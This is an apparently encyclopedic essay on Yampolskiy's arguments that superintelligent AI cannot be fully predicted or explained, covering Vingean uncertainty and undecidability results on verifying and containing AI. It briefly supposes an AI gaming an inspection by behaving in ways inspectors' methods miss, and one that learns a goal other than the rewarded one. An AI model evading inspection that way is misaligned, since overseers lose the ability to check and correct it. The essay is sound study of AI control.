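# Yampolskiy's arguments that superintelligent AI cannot be predicted or explained

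## What Yampolskiy claims

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab. He has worked for about fifteen years on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing harm, and much of that work is about which of the field's goals are achievable even in principle. In 2019 he wrote two short papers about superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any person. In *Unpredictability of AI*, he argued that people cannot predict everything such a system will do. Three weeks later, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the system could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations it could give.

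The papers appeared as preprints dated 29 May and 20 June 2019, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* published both in 2020. In the journal, *Unpredictability of AI* gained the subtitle "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The "all" is useful because the short title alone could suggest that nothing about a smarter agent's conduct is predictable, which Yampolskiy does not claim.

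### The three claims

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as "our inability to precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. For example, the spectators and programmers of a chess program may all know that its goal is to win, and most may expect it to, without foreseeing that it will give up its queen in a level position. He credits the underlying idea to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy's one-paragraph proof argues that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and so would be just as smart.

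The definition concerns consistent prediction of specific actions. A spectator who guessed the queen sacrifice would not have refuted the claim, because one lucky guess is not consistent prediction. Nor would a spectator who said the program would "do something aggressive", since that names no specific action. To refute it, someone would have to predict the program's exact moves again and again.

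Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation for some decisions that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". For example, if the chess program that gave up its queen is a neural network, its choice came from millions of numerical weights acting together. A list of every weight would be perfectly accurate, but the spectators would learn nothing from it. Any club player could follow a sentence about opening lines towards the enemy king, but that would leave out most of what went into the choice.

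Yampolskiy defines incomprehensibility to mean that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. In his example, a chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could check that proof. But if the forced win took 200 moves, a proof that answered every possible reply might include more positions than anyone could read in a lifetime, so nobody could follow it even though it was complete and accurate.

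Unpredictability is clearly separate from the other two. The queen sacrifice can surprise everyone and still have a short, complete explanation. A rival who has studied the program for years might also predict that it will give up the queen, even though nobody can explain why it does.

Unexplainability and incomprehensibility are much harder to distinguish. A decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no person can completely understand any accurate explanation of it. If "comprehensible" means comprehensible to humans, the two definitions cover the same decisions. But Yampolskiy gives them different causes. He attributes unexplainability to the need to compress a huge computation into a shorter explanation, a problem he thinks would remain if the listener were another AI. He attributes incomprehensibility to the limits of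 the human mind. He distinguishes the two more clearly in his abstract, where he claims that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that humans could not understand their explanations of some others.

### What an impossibility result is

Yampolskiy presents all three claims as impossibility results. In their survey of such results, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe an impossibility theorem as one showing that a problem "cannot be solved as described in the claim". The result holds only for the problem as stated and under the stated assumptions, so the problem may be solvable if it is restated or an assumption is dropped.

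*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a long sequel to the two papers, includes among its evidence a result from research on algorithmic fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, studied programs that sort people into "yes" and "no", for instance likely and unlikely to repay a loan. One might want such a program to wrongly reject people at the same rate in two groups, to wrongly accept them at the same rate, and to have its "yes" mean the same thing in both. The researchers proved that no program can do all three unless it never makes a mistake or exactly the same share of people in each group repay, so anyone applying the theorem knows to check for those two exceptions.

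In the same paper, Yampolskiy borrows a distinction between two meanings of "impossible" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The word may refer to a mathematical proof that depends on specified axioms, or only mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is looking for impossibility in the first sense.

Yampolskiy is more cautious in his survey with Brcic than in his 2019 papers. In the abstract of the unpredictability paper, he wrote "We prove that it is impossible". Two years later, he and Brcic list the unpredictability of superhuman AI as proven but not rigorously, and add the query "definition of superhuman?" They list unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, and note the assumptions behind them, chiefly that an explanation is a kind of proof. The query about "superhuman" is fair, since neither 2019 paper defines "smarter" beyond a comparison with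 people.

### Three borrowed theorems

The 2019 papers also lean on three established results from logic and computer science. Nobody disputes these, though people often state them loosely.

Yampolskiy's unpredictability paper cites Rice's theorem, which concerns what computer programs do rather than how their code is written. The theorem says that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as printing the number 7 at some point, no general procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. This generalises Alan Turing's finding that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still going after ten minutes might stop in the eleventh, or never. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, and for many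 particular programs the answer is easy to find and prove.

The counting argument in the paper on explanation is about compression. A compression method is lossless if the original can always be recovered exactly. There are eight strings of three binary digits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. A method that shortened all eight would have to give two of them the same compressed form, and the original could not be recovered from it. No lossless method can shorten every string of any given length N, because there are 2^N such strings and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Most strings hardly shrink at all, and fewer than one in five hundred can lose ten digits or more under any given method. This argument cannot be used to identify which strings will compress well. Ordinary text and pictures do, because they are full of patterns.

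The paper on explanation also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns mathematical proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine could apply mechanically. If such a system never proves a contradiction and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Either the statement or its negation is true, so some arithmetical truth has no proof in that system. Yampolskiy says more briefly that some true conjectures are unprovable, which omits the qualification "in that system". A stronger system may well prove the missing truth, although there will be other truths it cannot prove.

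### The limits the papers set themselves

Yampolskiy's claims are narrower than the titles of his papers. In the unpredictability paper, he says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible and that his result only limits its accuracy. He also devotes several pages to what other writers think we could still foresee. One of them, the physicist Michael Nielsen, proposed starting with the laws of physics, which exclude some futures however intelligent the machines become.

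The paper on explanation has a similar restriction. Yampolskiy writes that simple programs in restricted domains, such as tic-tac-toe, are both explainable and comprehensible. The game has only a few thousand possible positions, so a complete account of how a program plays it could fit in a booklet. He sees a spectrum between such a program and a superintelligence, from systems we can explain completely to systems we cannot explain at all.

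Both papers focus on a superintelligence acting in domains that are new to it. Their definitions are broader and cover any "intelligent system", and Yampolskiy thinks we already see unpredictability in narrow programs with superhuman skill. For example, the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win but not which moves it would play. His proof, however, covers only systems smarter than any person.

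### What the claims are for

Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that "100% safe AI" will forever be impossible, but that "we can still strive for Safer AI", because we can make some predictions about the systems we design. In the paper on explanation, his practical concern is accidents, because engineers who cannot get an accurate account of why a system failed will struggle to prevent the next failure. He also warns that people who get used to accepting a machine's answers without reasons will not notice if the answers become wrong or manipulative.

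The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had partly funded the research, interviewed Yampolskiy for the podcast *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). The interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked whether we could have very high confidence in a system even if we can perhaps never be completely certain about it. Yampolskiy answered that a system making a billion decisions a minute would fail on its first day even if it were almost perfectly reliable. He said that a failure in ordinary computer security means somebody loses a credit card number and gets a new one, whereas with superintelligence the loss could be all of humanity.

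This is a serious answer, but it is a different kind of argument. It depends on how often errors occur and whether a single error could be fatal or would leave people time to correct it, and no theorem about exact prediction settles either point.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He draws on a large body of evidence from fields as different as control theory and ethics, and reprints his proof of unpredictability and his definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as part of the case. He had earlier said only that complete safety is out of reach, but here he says of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". He still ends by calling for more safety research and funding, because he thinks effort can make AI safer, and he says governments should consider limited moratoriums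 and partial bans. Yampolskiy (2022) published a revised version in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility*. His book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) covers unpredictability in its second chapter and unexplainability and incomprehensibility in its third, before a chapter on uncontrollability.

By September 2026 his recommendation had become stricter. "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban," he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. The ban would cover general superintelligence, and he compared hoping to control such a system to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. He argues that unpredictability limits testing. Someone who writes a flight-scheduling program can list the ways it might go wrong and check for them, such as booking a flight that leaves after the traveller needs to arrive. Nobody can write such a list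 for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

He would still allow narrow tools, even superhuman ones, and gave the example of a model that only predicts how proteins fold. This matches the distinction he made in 2019 between narrow and general systems, but his reason for it must have changed. Tic-tac-toe was exempt because a person could understand everything the program did. A protein-folding network has many millions of weights, and by the 2019 paper's argument, a fully accurate explanation of its output would be as useless to a human reader as the chess program's. If such a tool is acceptable, the reason must be its limited abilities rather than its explainability.

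## The argument that people cannot predict a smarter agent

Yampolskiy's proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence takes four sentences. It is a proof by contradiction, so it starts by assuming the opposite of what he wants to show. As numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Some person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Whoever can predict an agent's decisions can make the same decisions.
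3. Whoever makes the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent.
4. No person is as smart as a superintelligence.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that some person is as smart as a superintelligence, which contradicts step 4, so at least one step must be false. Yampolskiy rejects step 1, because step 4 is the definition of superintelligence. His conclusion therefore depends on steps 2 and 3, which he states without argument.

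### The strongest reading

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, uses the same reasoning. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making the same moves. Unlike Yampolskiy's proof, the entry limits its claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to predictions made without the help of a machine.

Both limits are needed. A child who has learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly is as good at it as any machine could be, so there is no smarter player for the child to predict. And someone with a computer may predict moves that nobody could work out without one.

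The argument is strongest if the person must also predict as fast as the machine decides, and be able to say what it would do in any situation, including situations that never come up. Someone who could do all this would get the same results as the machine at everything, in the same time and without help. If "smarter" means making better decisions, the machine would not be smarter than that person. On this reading the proof is sound, but it holds almost by definition.

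### Testing the premises

Without those conditions, step 2 can fail. Suppose someone scripts a chess game and gives a spectator the list of moves. The spectator can predict every move but would be no better at playing another game.

If a superintelligence published its plans a day ahead and always kept to them, its overseers could foresee everything it did in the outside world by reading the plans, without being any smarter. They could not have predicted the plans themselves, so the proof still holds if "all decisions" includes decisions about what to plan. But overseers who can read a plan and veto it may not need to predict it.

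Step 3 treats intelligence as showing entirely in decisions. Measuring skill by decisions is reasonable, at least in chess. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) estimated players' strength from the quality of their moves, as judged by a powerful chess program, instead of from their results. A person who always found the program's own moves would score as well as the program on such a measure.

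The same decision can take one agent far more effort than another. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy define intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", and add that exhaustive search with unlimited resources would not count. By this definition, two agents could make identical decisions and still differ in intelligence if one took a thousand times as long. Step 3 is then false unless the person also works about as fast as the machine and uses about as few resources.

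Step 4 is true by definition, but the definition is vague. A system might be smarter than any person overall and still be no better than the best people at some task. The proof would then not rule out a person predicting everything the system did at that task. The definition also compares the system with individual people, so the proof does not rule out prediction by a large team, or by a person working with other machines.

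An agent can also be unpredictable to others who are just as intelligent. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result about games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Even perfectly rational players in these games cannot be sure of predicting each other, because each one's choices affect what the other does.

### How much prediction is left

The proof shows only that a person cannot predict *all* of a smarter agent's decisions. Its conclusion would be true even of someone who failed to predict just one decision in a million.

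Suppose a chess program makes 40 moves in a game, and a spectator tries to predict each one, with errors that are independent of one another. A spectator who is right 99% of the time has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of predicting every move. At 90% accuracy, the chance falls to about 1.5%. So a modest error rate soon makes a perfect record unlikely, as the proof would suggest. But the second spectator still predicts most of the moves correctly, about 36 out of 40 on average.

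Treating each prediction as independent is a simplification. A spectator who understands the program's plan will probably get several moves right in a row, and one who misreads it will get several wrong. If errors cluster like this, spectators will predict every move of a game more often than the calculation suggests. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a talk on modelling how people choose chess moves, describes a method that corrects for the dependence between successive decisions.

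Human players choose the same move as strong chess programs much less than 90% of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared people's moves with those of versions of Leela, a neural-network chess program. One strong version chose the same move as the human player about 40% of the time, and no version did so more than 46% of the time. The people were choosing their own moves, not guessing Leela's, so the figures do not measure how well they could have predicted it. But they show that asking "what would I play?" is a poor way to predict a much stronger player.

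The 40% figure was the same for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900, roughly the range from casual to strong club players. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an agent's actions change an observer's beliefs, and his rule of thumb is that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. If agreement on moves is a fair substitute for that measure, a large gap in skill had no visible effect, which fits poorly with his rule. The comparison is rough, though, because weaker players reach different positions, and those may contain more obvious moves.

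Machines can learn to imitate a stronger player quite well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes neural networks trained on about 15 billion move evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations. The networks played without searching, yet the best reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish is still much stronger, but the result shows that an imperfect imitation of a very strong player can itself be a strong player. Steps 2 and 3 therefore seem to hold by degrees, since a better imitation comes closer to the original player's skill.

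Average accuracy can still hide the errors that matter most. Many chess moves are easy to predict, such as recapturing a piece. A program that consistently beats a person does so because of moves the person would not have made. A spectator who predicted 39 of 40 moves but missed the queen sacrifice that decided the game would still be 97.5% accurate. Other misses are harmless because the program chose between two equally good moves.

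### Working through the computation

In a comment below the Arbital entry, a reader objects that Deep Blue is a program, so a person could in principle carry out its calculations with pencil and paper and find out exactly what it will play. The commenter concludes that whether Deep Blue is "better than us" depends on whether we count speed as part of intelligence.

The usual reply, which the commenter accepts, is that this would take far too long. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and over a thousand years to reproduce three minutes. The reply is decisive about what people can do in practice, and a superintelligence would presumably need far more computation than Deep Blue.

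But it changes the argument, because the obstacle is now the amount of work, which plays no part in the original proof. The patient calculator makes the same decisions as Deep Blue, so step 3 implies that the calculator is as smart as Deep Blue. Anyone who denies this has to reject step 3. Either way, without the condition about real time, the proof does not show that this kind of prediction is impossible.

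Running a copy of the system on another computer avoids the delay. Given the same inputs and random numbers, the copy would make the same decisions. Arbital's condition about machine aid excludes this. The exclusion is reasonable if the question is what an unaided mind can do, but less clearly so if it is what the people in charge of an AI can find out, since they could use a computer.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory to show how much a person could gain from knowing a machine's strategy. Its theorem is that a machine cannot outperform a person in every game if the person knows the machine's strategy, plays rationally, and can choose freely without the machine controlling or foreseeing the choice. The person can then work out the best reply. A person who doesn't know the strategy can only reply to a belief about it, which may be wrong,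 and the machine may still be superhuman.

Overseers who run a copy of a system to predict its actions must give the copy the inputs that the original will receive. If the system acts in the world, many of those inputs depend on events that have not happened yet. The overseers could instead pause the original before each action and let the copy go first, but this would slow the original down, and they would still have to judge whether the action was good.

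### How the survey grades the proof

In the 2021 version of their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark each result as proved (Y), not proved (N), or proved without rigor (a tilde). They give Yampolskiy's own proof of unpredictability a Y, qualified by a tilde and a query about the definition of "superhuman".

The table also sorts each result by the kind of limit behind it: deduction (what one can prove), induction (what one can infer from limited experience), indistinguishable explanations, trade-offs, or shortages of computing power. The survey puts unpredictability under induction and Rice's theorem under deduction, which is a little surprising because the 2019 paper uses Rice's theorem to introduce unpredictability.

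Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful, and ask "short of perfection, how much predictability is sufficient?" They do not answer, and no single threshold would suit every system, because an error rate that is fine for a chess program may be intolerable in a system that controls weapons.

The survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in August 2023. In it, Brcic and Yampolskiy still list unpredictability as proved, with the same query about "superhuman" and the same open question, but they changed the grades of the other two claims.

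### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy mentions two results from computer science before he gives his proof. The first is Rice's theorem, which, as the previous section explained, rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program has a certain behaviour. The second is computational irreducibility, an idea of the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, who argued that the only way to learn what some programs will do is to run them.

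Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility are not steps in the proof, and neither depends on a difference in intelligence. Even a superintelligence could not write the general procedure that Rice's theorem rules out, or find a shortcut for an irreducible computation. Anyone who can run an irreducible program in advance can still predict its behavior perfectly.

Irreducibility also applies to predicting exact detail. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to simple fixed rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some automata follow simpler rules at a larger scale, even though there is no shortcut for predicting them cell by cell.

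Near the end of the paper, Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that there are fundamental limits on verifying that "a particular piece of code will always satisfy desirable properties" unless we execute it. Their claim goes further than Rice's theorem.

Rahwan and Cebrian also co-wrote *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a 2021 paper led by Manuel Alfonseca. The paper describes a program that runs another program and then, if that one finishes, does something harmful. The combined program is harmful exactly when the inner program stops. A perfect checker for harm could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every program.

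Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to Alfonseca and colleagues the same year in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They were not writing about Yampolskiy, but their main objection also applies to the passage he quotes. They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

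Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answered that engineers could design it not to, and that a sensible system would mostly run programs likely to finish and to help with its task. A person with paper and pencil could also carry out any program in principle, but that does not make us call people unpredictable in principle. CSER granted that advanced AI may be very hard to predict in practice.

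### The theorems of 2026

More recent papers have tried to apply these limits directly to AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether a general AI capable of any computation is aligned. The CSER objection still applies to this argument if the aim is to check one particular system. But the paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AI could be safe without its safety being provable in a given formal system, and this could be true of a single machine.

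Franco and Gershenson (2026) answer CSER more directly in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They describe one fixed, very simple agent that passes its input to a software tool and runs a dangerous program if the tool finishes. If the tool can run any program it receives, no algorithm can decide for every input whether this agent will become dangerous.

This result assumes that the tool may run forever. Real agents have time limits and finite memory, and Franco and Gershenson show that safety then becomes decidable, provided that the list of dangerous programs is itself checkable. Deciding it may still take far too much computation. A checker that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible state of its memory, and a memory of just 100 entries, each either 0 or 1, has more than 10^30 states. Reading the agent's code does not remove the difficulty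 in the worst case, unless most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. Franco and Gershenson rule out complete verification, but they say that safe agents may still be possible to build.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide which programs may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Anyone who sees a program open the safe knows it has broken the rule, but watching it leave the safe closed for a million steps does not show that it always will.

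He gives the example of a short program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, there is no such number. To certify this program as safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. So a particular program can be extremely hard to predict, even if its code is short and clear.

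Pérez-Acle also shows that a time limit makes the question answerable but not necessarily quick to answer. A program can run the gatekeeper's checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that finishes early enough will be wrong about that program, so one that is always right must sometimes use nearly all the time allowed. The argument requires programs that can simulate the checker and refer to their own code.

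Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. When he watched each one for only 8 steps, he missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but when he watched for 128 steps, he missed none that he could classify. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a capable AI that is trying to pass an inspection, because it might look for behaviour that the inspectors' methods would miss.

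None of these theorems repairs Yampolskiy's proof. They limit a superintelligent checker as much as a human one, and the programs on which a checker fails need not be intelligent. They also concern whether a program will ever do something forbidden, not which action it will take next.

One reply to Yampolskiy's arguments is to build systems that are easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment. They propose building a guarantee of alignment into the system's architecture from the start, along with a guarantee that it always finishes its computation. Pérez-Acle points to the eBPF verifier as a working example in ordinary software. eBPF is a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, and its verifier accepts only programs it can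 prove safe, though it also rejects some harmless ones.

Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could work within restrictions like these, which might also make it much less useful. But the approach does not require anyone to predict the system's decisions. An engineer who doesn't know what a program will do can still prove that it contains no instruction to open the safe.

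## Vingean uncertainty: unknown moves, known outcomes

The idea behind Yampolskiy's proof began as a writer's problem. In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The chimpanzee escapes from the most secure base in America, and a general then opposes trying the technique on a person because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we."

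Vinge planned a more important sequel about the first human with such a link but never wrote it. In an afterword in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled once trying something similar, which the editor John W. Campbell turned down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

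Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into a forecast about the real world. He expected superhuman intelligence by about 2030, and wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Given enough time, a person could work out for themselves what a merely faster mind had concluded, but to reach the conclusions of a mind that was better in kind, they might have to carry out its calculations by hand without understanding them.

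In 1998, for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Yampolskiy quotes two of the replies at length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several were competing, he thought economic theory would predict some of their behaviour. He also thought people might foresee much more by asking what values its makers would have, because a powerful enough system would reshape the world to fit its values. Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to claim that no useful predictions were possible, and he wanted to start from the laws of physics.

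In the email discussion that followed, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Vinge (1998) restated his claim, saying that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is a much weaker claim than that of an opaque wall, and Bostrom and Nielsen could both have accepted it.

### From the story to the principle

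In three blog posts in October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how someone could predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky, who played about two games a year, could predict that he would lose even though he couldn't predict Kasparov's moves.

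*Belief in Intelligence* compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe the driver wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

Vinge's Principle, as Arbital states it, covers only the inability to predict a smarter agent's actions, and it applies only where perfect play is out of reach and the predictor has no help from a machine. Yampolskiy cites the principle by name but states it more simply, as the claim that a lower intelligence "can't accurately predict all decisions of higher intelligence". He does say that the problem is worst in novel domains, which comes close to the condition about perfect play, but he never mentions help from a machine.

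Vingean uncertainty means that the more intelligent we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the more sure we are of the final outcome.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An example in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows how this differs from plain ignorance. Suppose a weak chess player faces Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a 5% chance. These odds are well calibrated, since Deep Blue must play exactly one of the 20. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random with the probabilities she assigned. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

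The forecasts agree because they leave out why each program chooses its move. Deep Blue plays a move because its search rates that move above the others. Suppose for simplicity that it always finds the best move. Then the player's 5% for a move is also her estimate of the chance that it is the best one. That estimate rises to 100% if Deep Blue plays the move but stays at 5% if RandomBlue does. Over 40 turns in which the program plays a move she gave 5%, Deep Blue would find the best move every time and RandomBlue about twice.

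When every move has a 5% chance, all are equally unexpected. Suppose instead that the player knows a little more chess and gives only a 1% chance to a move that leaves the queen open to capture. RandomBlue will make that move one time in a hundred, and when it does, she can be 99% sure that it had a better one. If Deep Blue makes the same move, she should conclude that the sacrifice works for a reason she has missed. The move is equally surprising in both cases, but it should raise her expectation of winning against RandomBlue and lower it against Deep Blue.

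In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky had described a similar opponent, a computer that chose its moves at random from his guesses about what Kasparov would play. He thought he would beat it easily.

The two sets of beliefs can differ because the player cannot work out all the consequences of a move. The rules of chess determine whether the queen sacrifice is best, so someone with unlimited computing power could find out without using Deep Blue's choice as evidence.

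### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an action changes an observer's beliefs, usually expressed in bits. If the player assigned probability p to a move and then sees it played, her beliefs about which move would come next have shifted by log₂(1/p) bits, or 4.3 bits for a 5% move and 6.6 bits for a 1% move.

These figures are the same whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue made the move, so this measure cannot be used to distinguish a brilliant opponent from a random one. Yampolskiy presumably wants it to make that distinction, since he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness".

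The measure works better on beliefs about the position. When Deep Blue gives up its queen, the player's belief that the sacrifice is best goes from 1% to 100%, a shift of 6.6 bits. When RandomBlue makes the same sacrifice, that belief does not change, so the surprise is zero. But somebody has to choose which beliefs to measure, and Yampolskiy does not specify any.

Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, fits this example badly. A player who gives each of 20 moves a 5% chance gets 4.3 bits of surprise from Deep Blue's move, and would get the same from a far stronger program. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Belief in Intelligence*. He would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, because for either player he could only look for the best move he could see himself.

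The result becomes easier to predict as the skill gap grows. Ignoring draws, the result of an even match carries one bit of information, but the average falls to about 0.08 bits if one side has a 99% chance of winning. A single number for "unpredictability" would hide this difference in predictability between moves and results.

### Strategies nobody had thought of

Chess players know all the legal moves, but outside games an agent may do something that no observer had considered. If an observer had assigned that action zero probability, the formula makes the surprise infinite, so Yampolskiy's rule of thumb may be closer to the truth here.

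An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another. A program that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them because it searches among options that people find hard to handle, so a surprising action is not good evidence that an agent is smarter than people.

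Even a perfect player can be contained in a domain as narrow as tic-tac-toe, but not if it can act outside the game. Every computer is part of a world much more complicated than the game it plays. In one joking example, the program turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it can win with strategies that people would not recognise as solutions even if they saw them in advance. People in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works.

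Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides about how common this would be. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so a smarter agent might find ways to influence people that nobody has imagined. The tenth century also could not have contained the twentieth, although people in both had the same kind of brain. But some domains seem well understood. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Arguments like this, and Nielsen's from physics, are as strong as our grounds for thinking we have the right laws.

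Outcomes can be predictable even under strong uncontainability. An eleventh-century householder who knew that an inventor wanted to cool the house, and usually got what he wanted, could expect a cool house but could not have foreseen a refrigerant leak.

### Where Yampolskiy and Arbital part

According to Arbital, we can still know some things about beings smarter than ourselves under Vingean uncertainty. Yampolskiy quotes this without objecting, and agrees that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He still concludes that completely safe AI is impossible.

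Yampolskiy's reason seems to be that an AI can cause harm on the way to a known outcome. He writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe or otherwise undesirable. For example, a passenger can know that she will reach the airport without knowing whether the driver will run a red light.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a system's known goal that the system is safe. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, and the prediction does not distinguish between them. But the argument does not show that safety can never be achieved. A goal can include conditions on how it is reached, as when a driver wants to arrive without hitting pedestrians. Engineers can also sometimes rule out a harmful step by proof, as they do with the eBPF verifier.

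Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who thought that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Such reasoning is called Vingean reflection. It matters most when an agent builds a successor, because the agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Arbital describes the formal work on this as slowly getting started, so Yampolskiy's opponents have a research programme but not yet a reliable method.

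### When the goal is learned

Deep Blue's opponents knew it was trying to win. In *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky points out that if he did not know which side Kasparov was playing, he could not predict whether Black or White would win, even knowing how skilled Kasparov was. Bostrom's reply to Vinge is weak because it also depends on knowing the goal, and it assumes that the machine will end up with its makers' values.

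The designers of a learning system may know only what they rewarded in training. The system could have learned a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards. Even then, we can still make a few predictions. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy similarly expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share some intermediate goals. But if we know only that an AI will want energy, we can't tell whether we would like how it uses that energy.

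*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far observers can predict an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. Its assumptions resemble the passenger's beliefs about the driver. The agent acts as if it has a model of cause and effect that is correct about what its decisions do in the familiar environment. It always chooses the decision its model rates best, and observers can see the quantity it is maximising. In the paper's terms, the agent is "weakly predictable" if observers can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one.

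In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how well each works on its current patients, 40% of whom have a certain blood-pressure reading. Its owners want to use it on new patients who also take a drug that gives everyone that reading.

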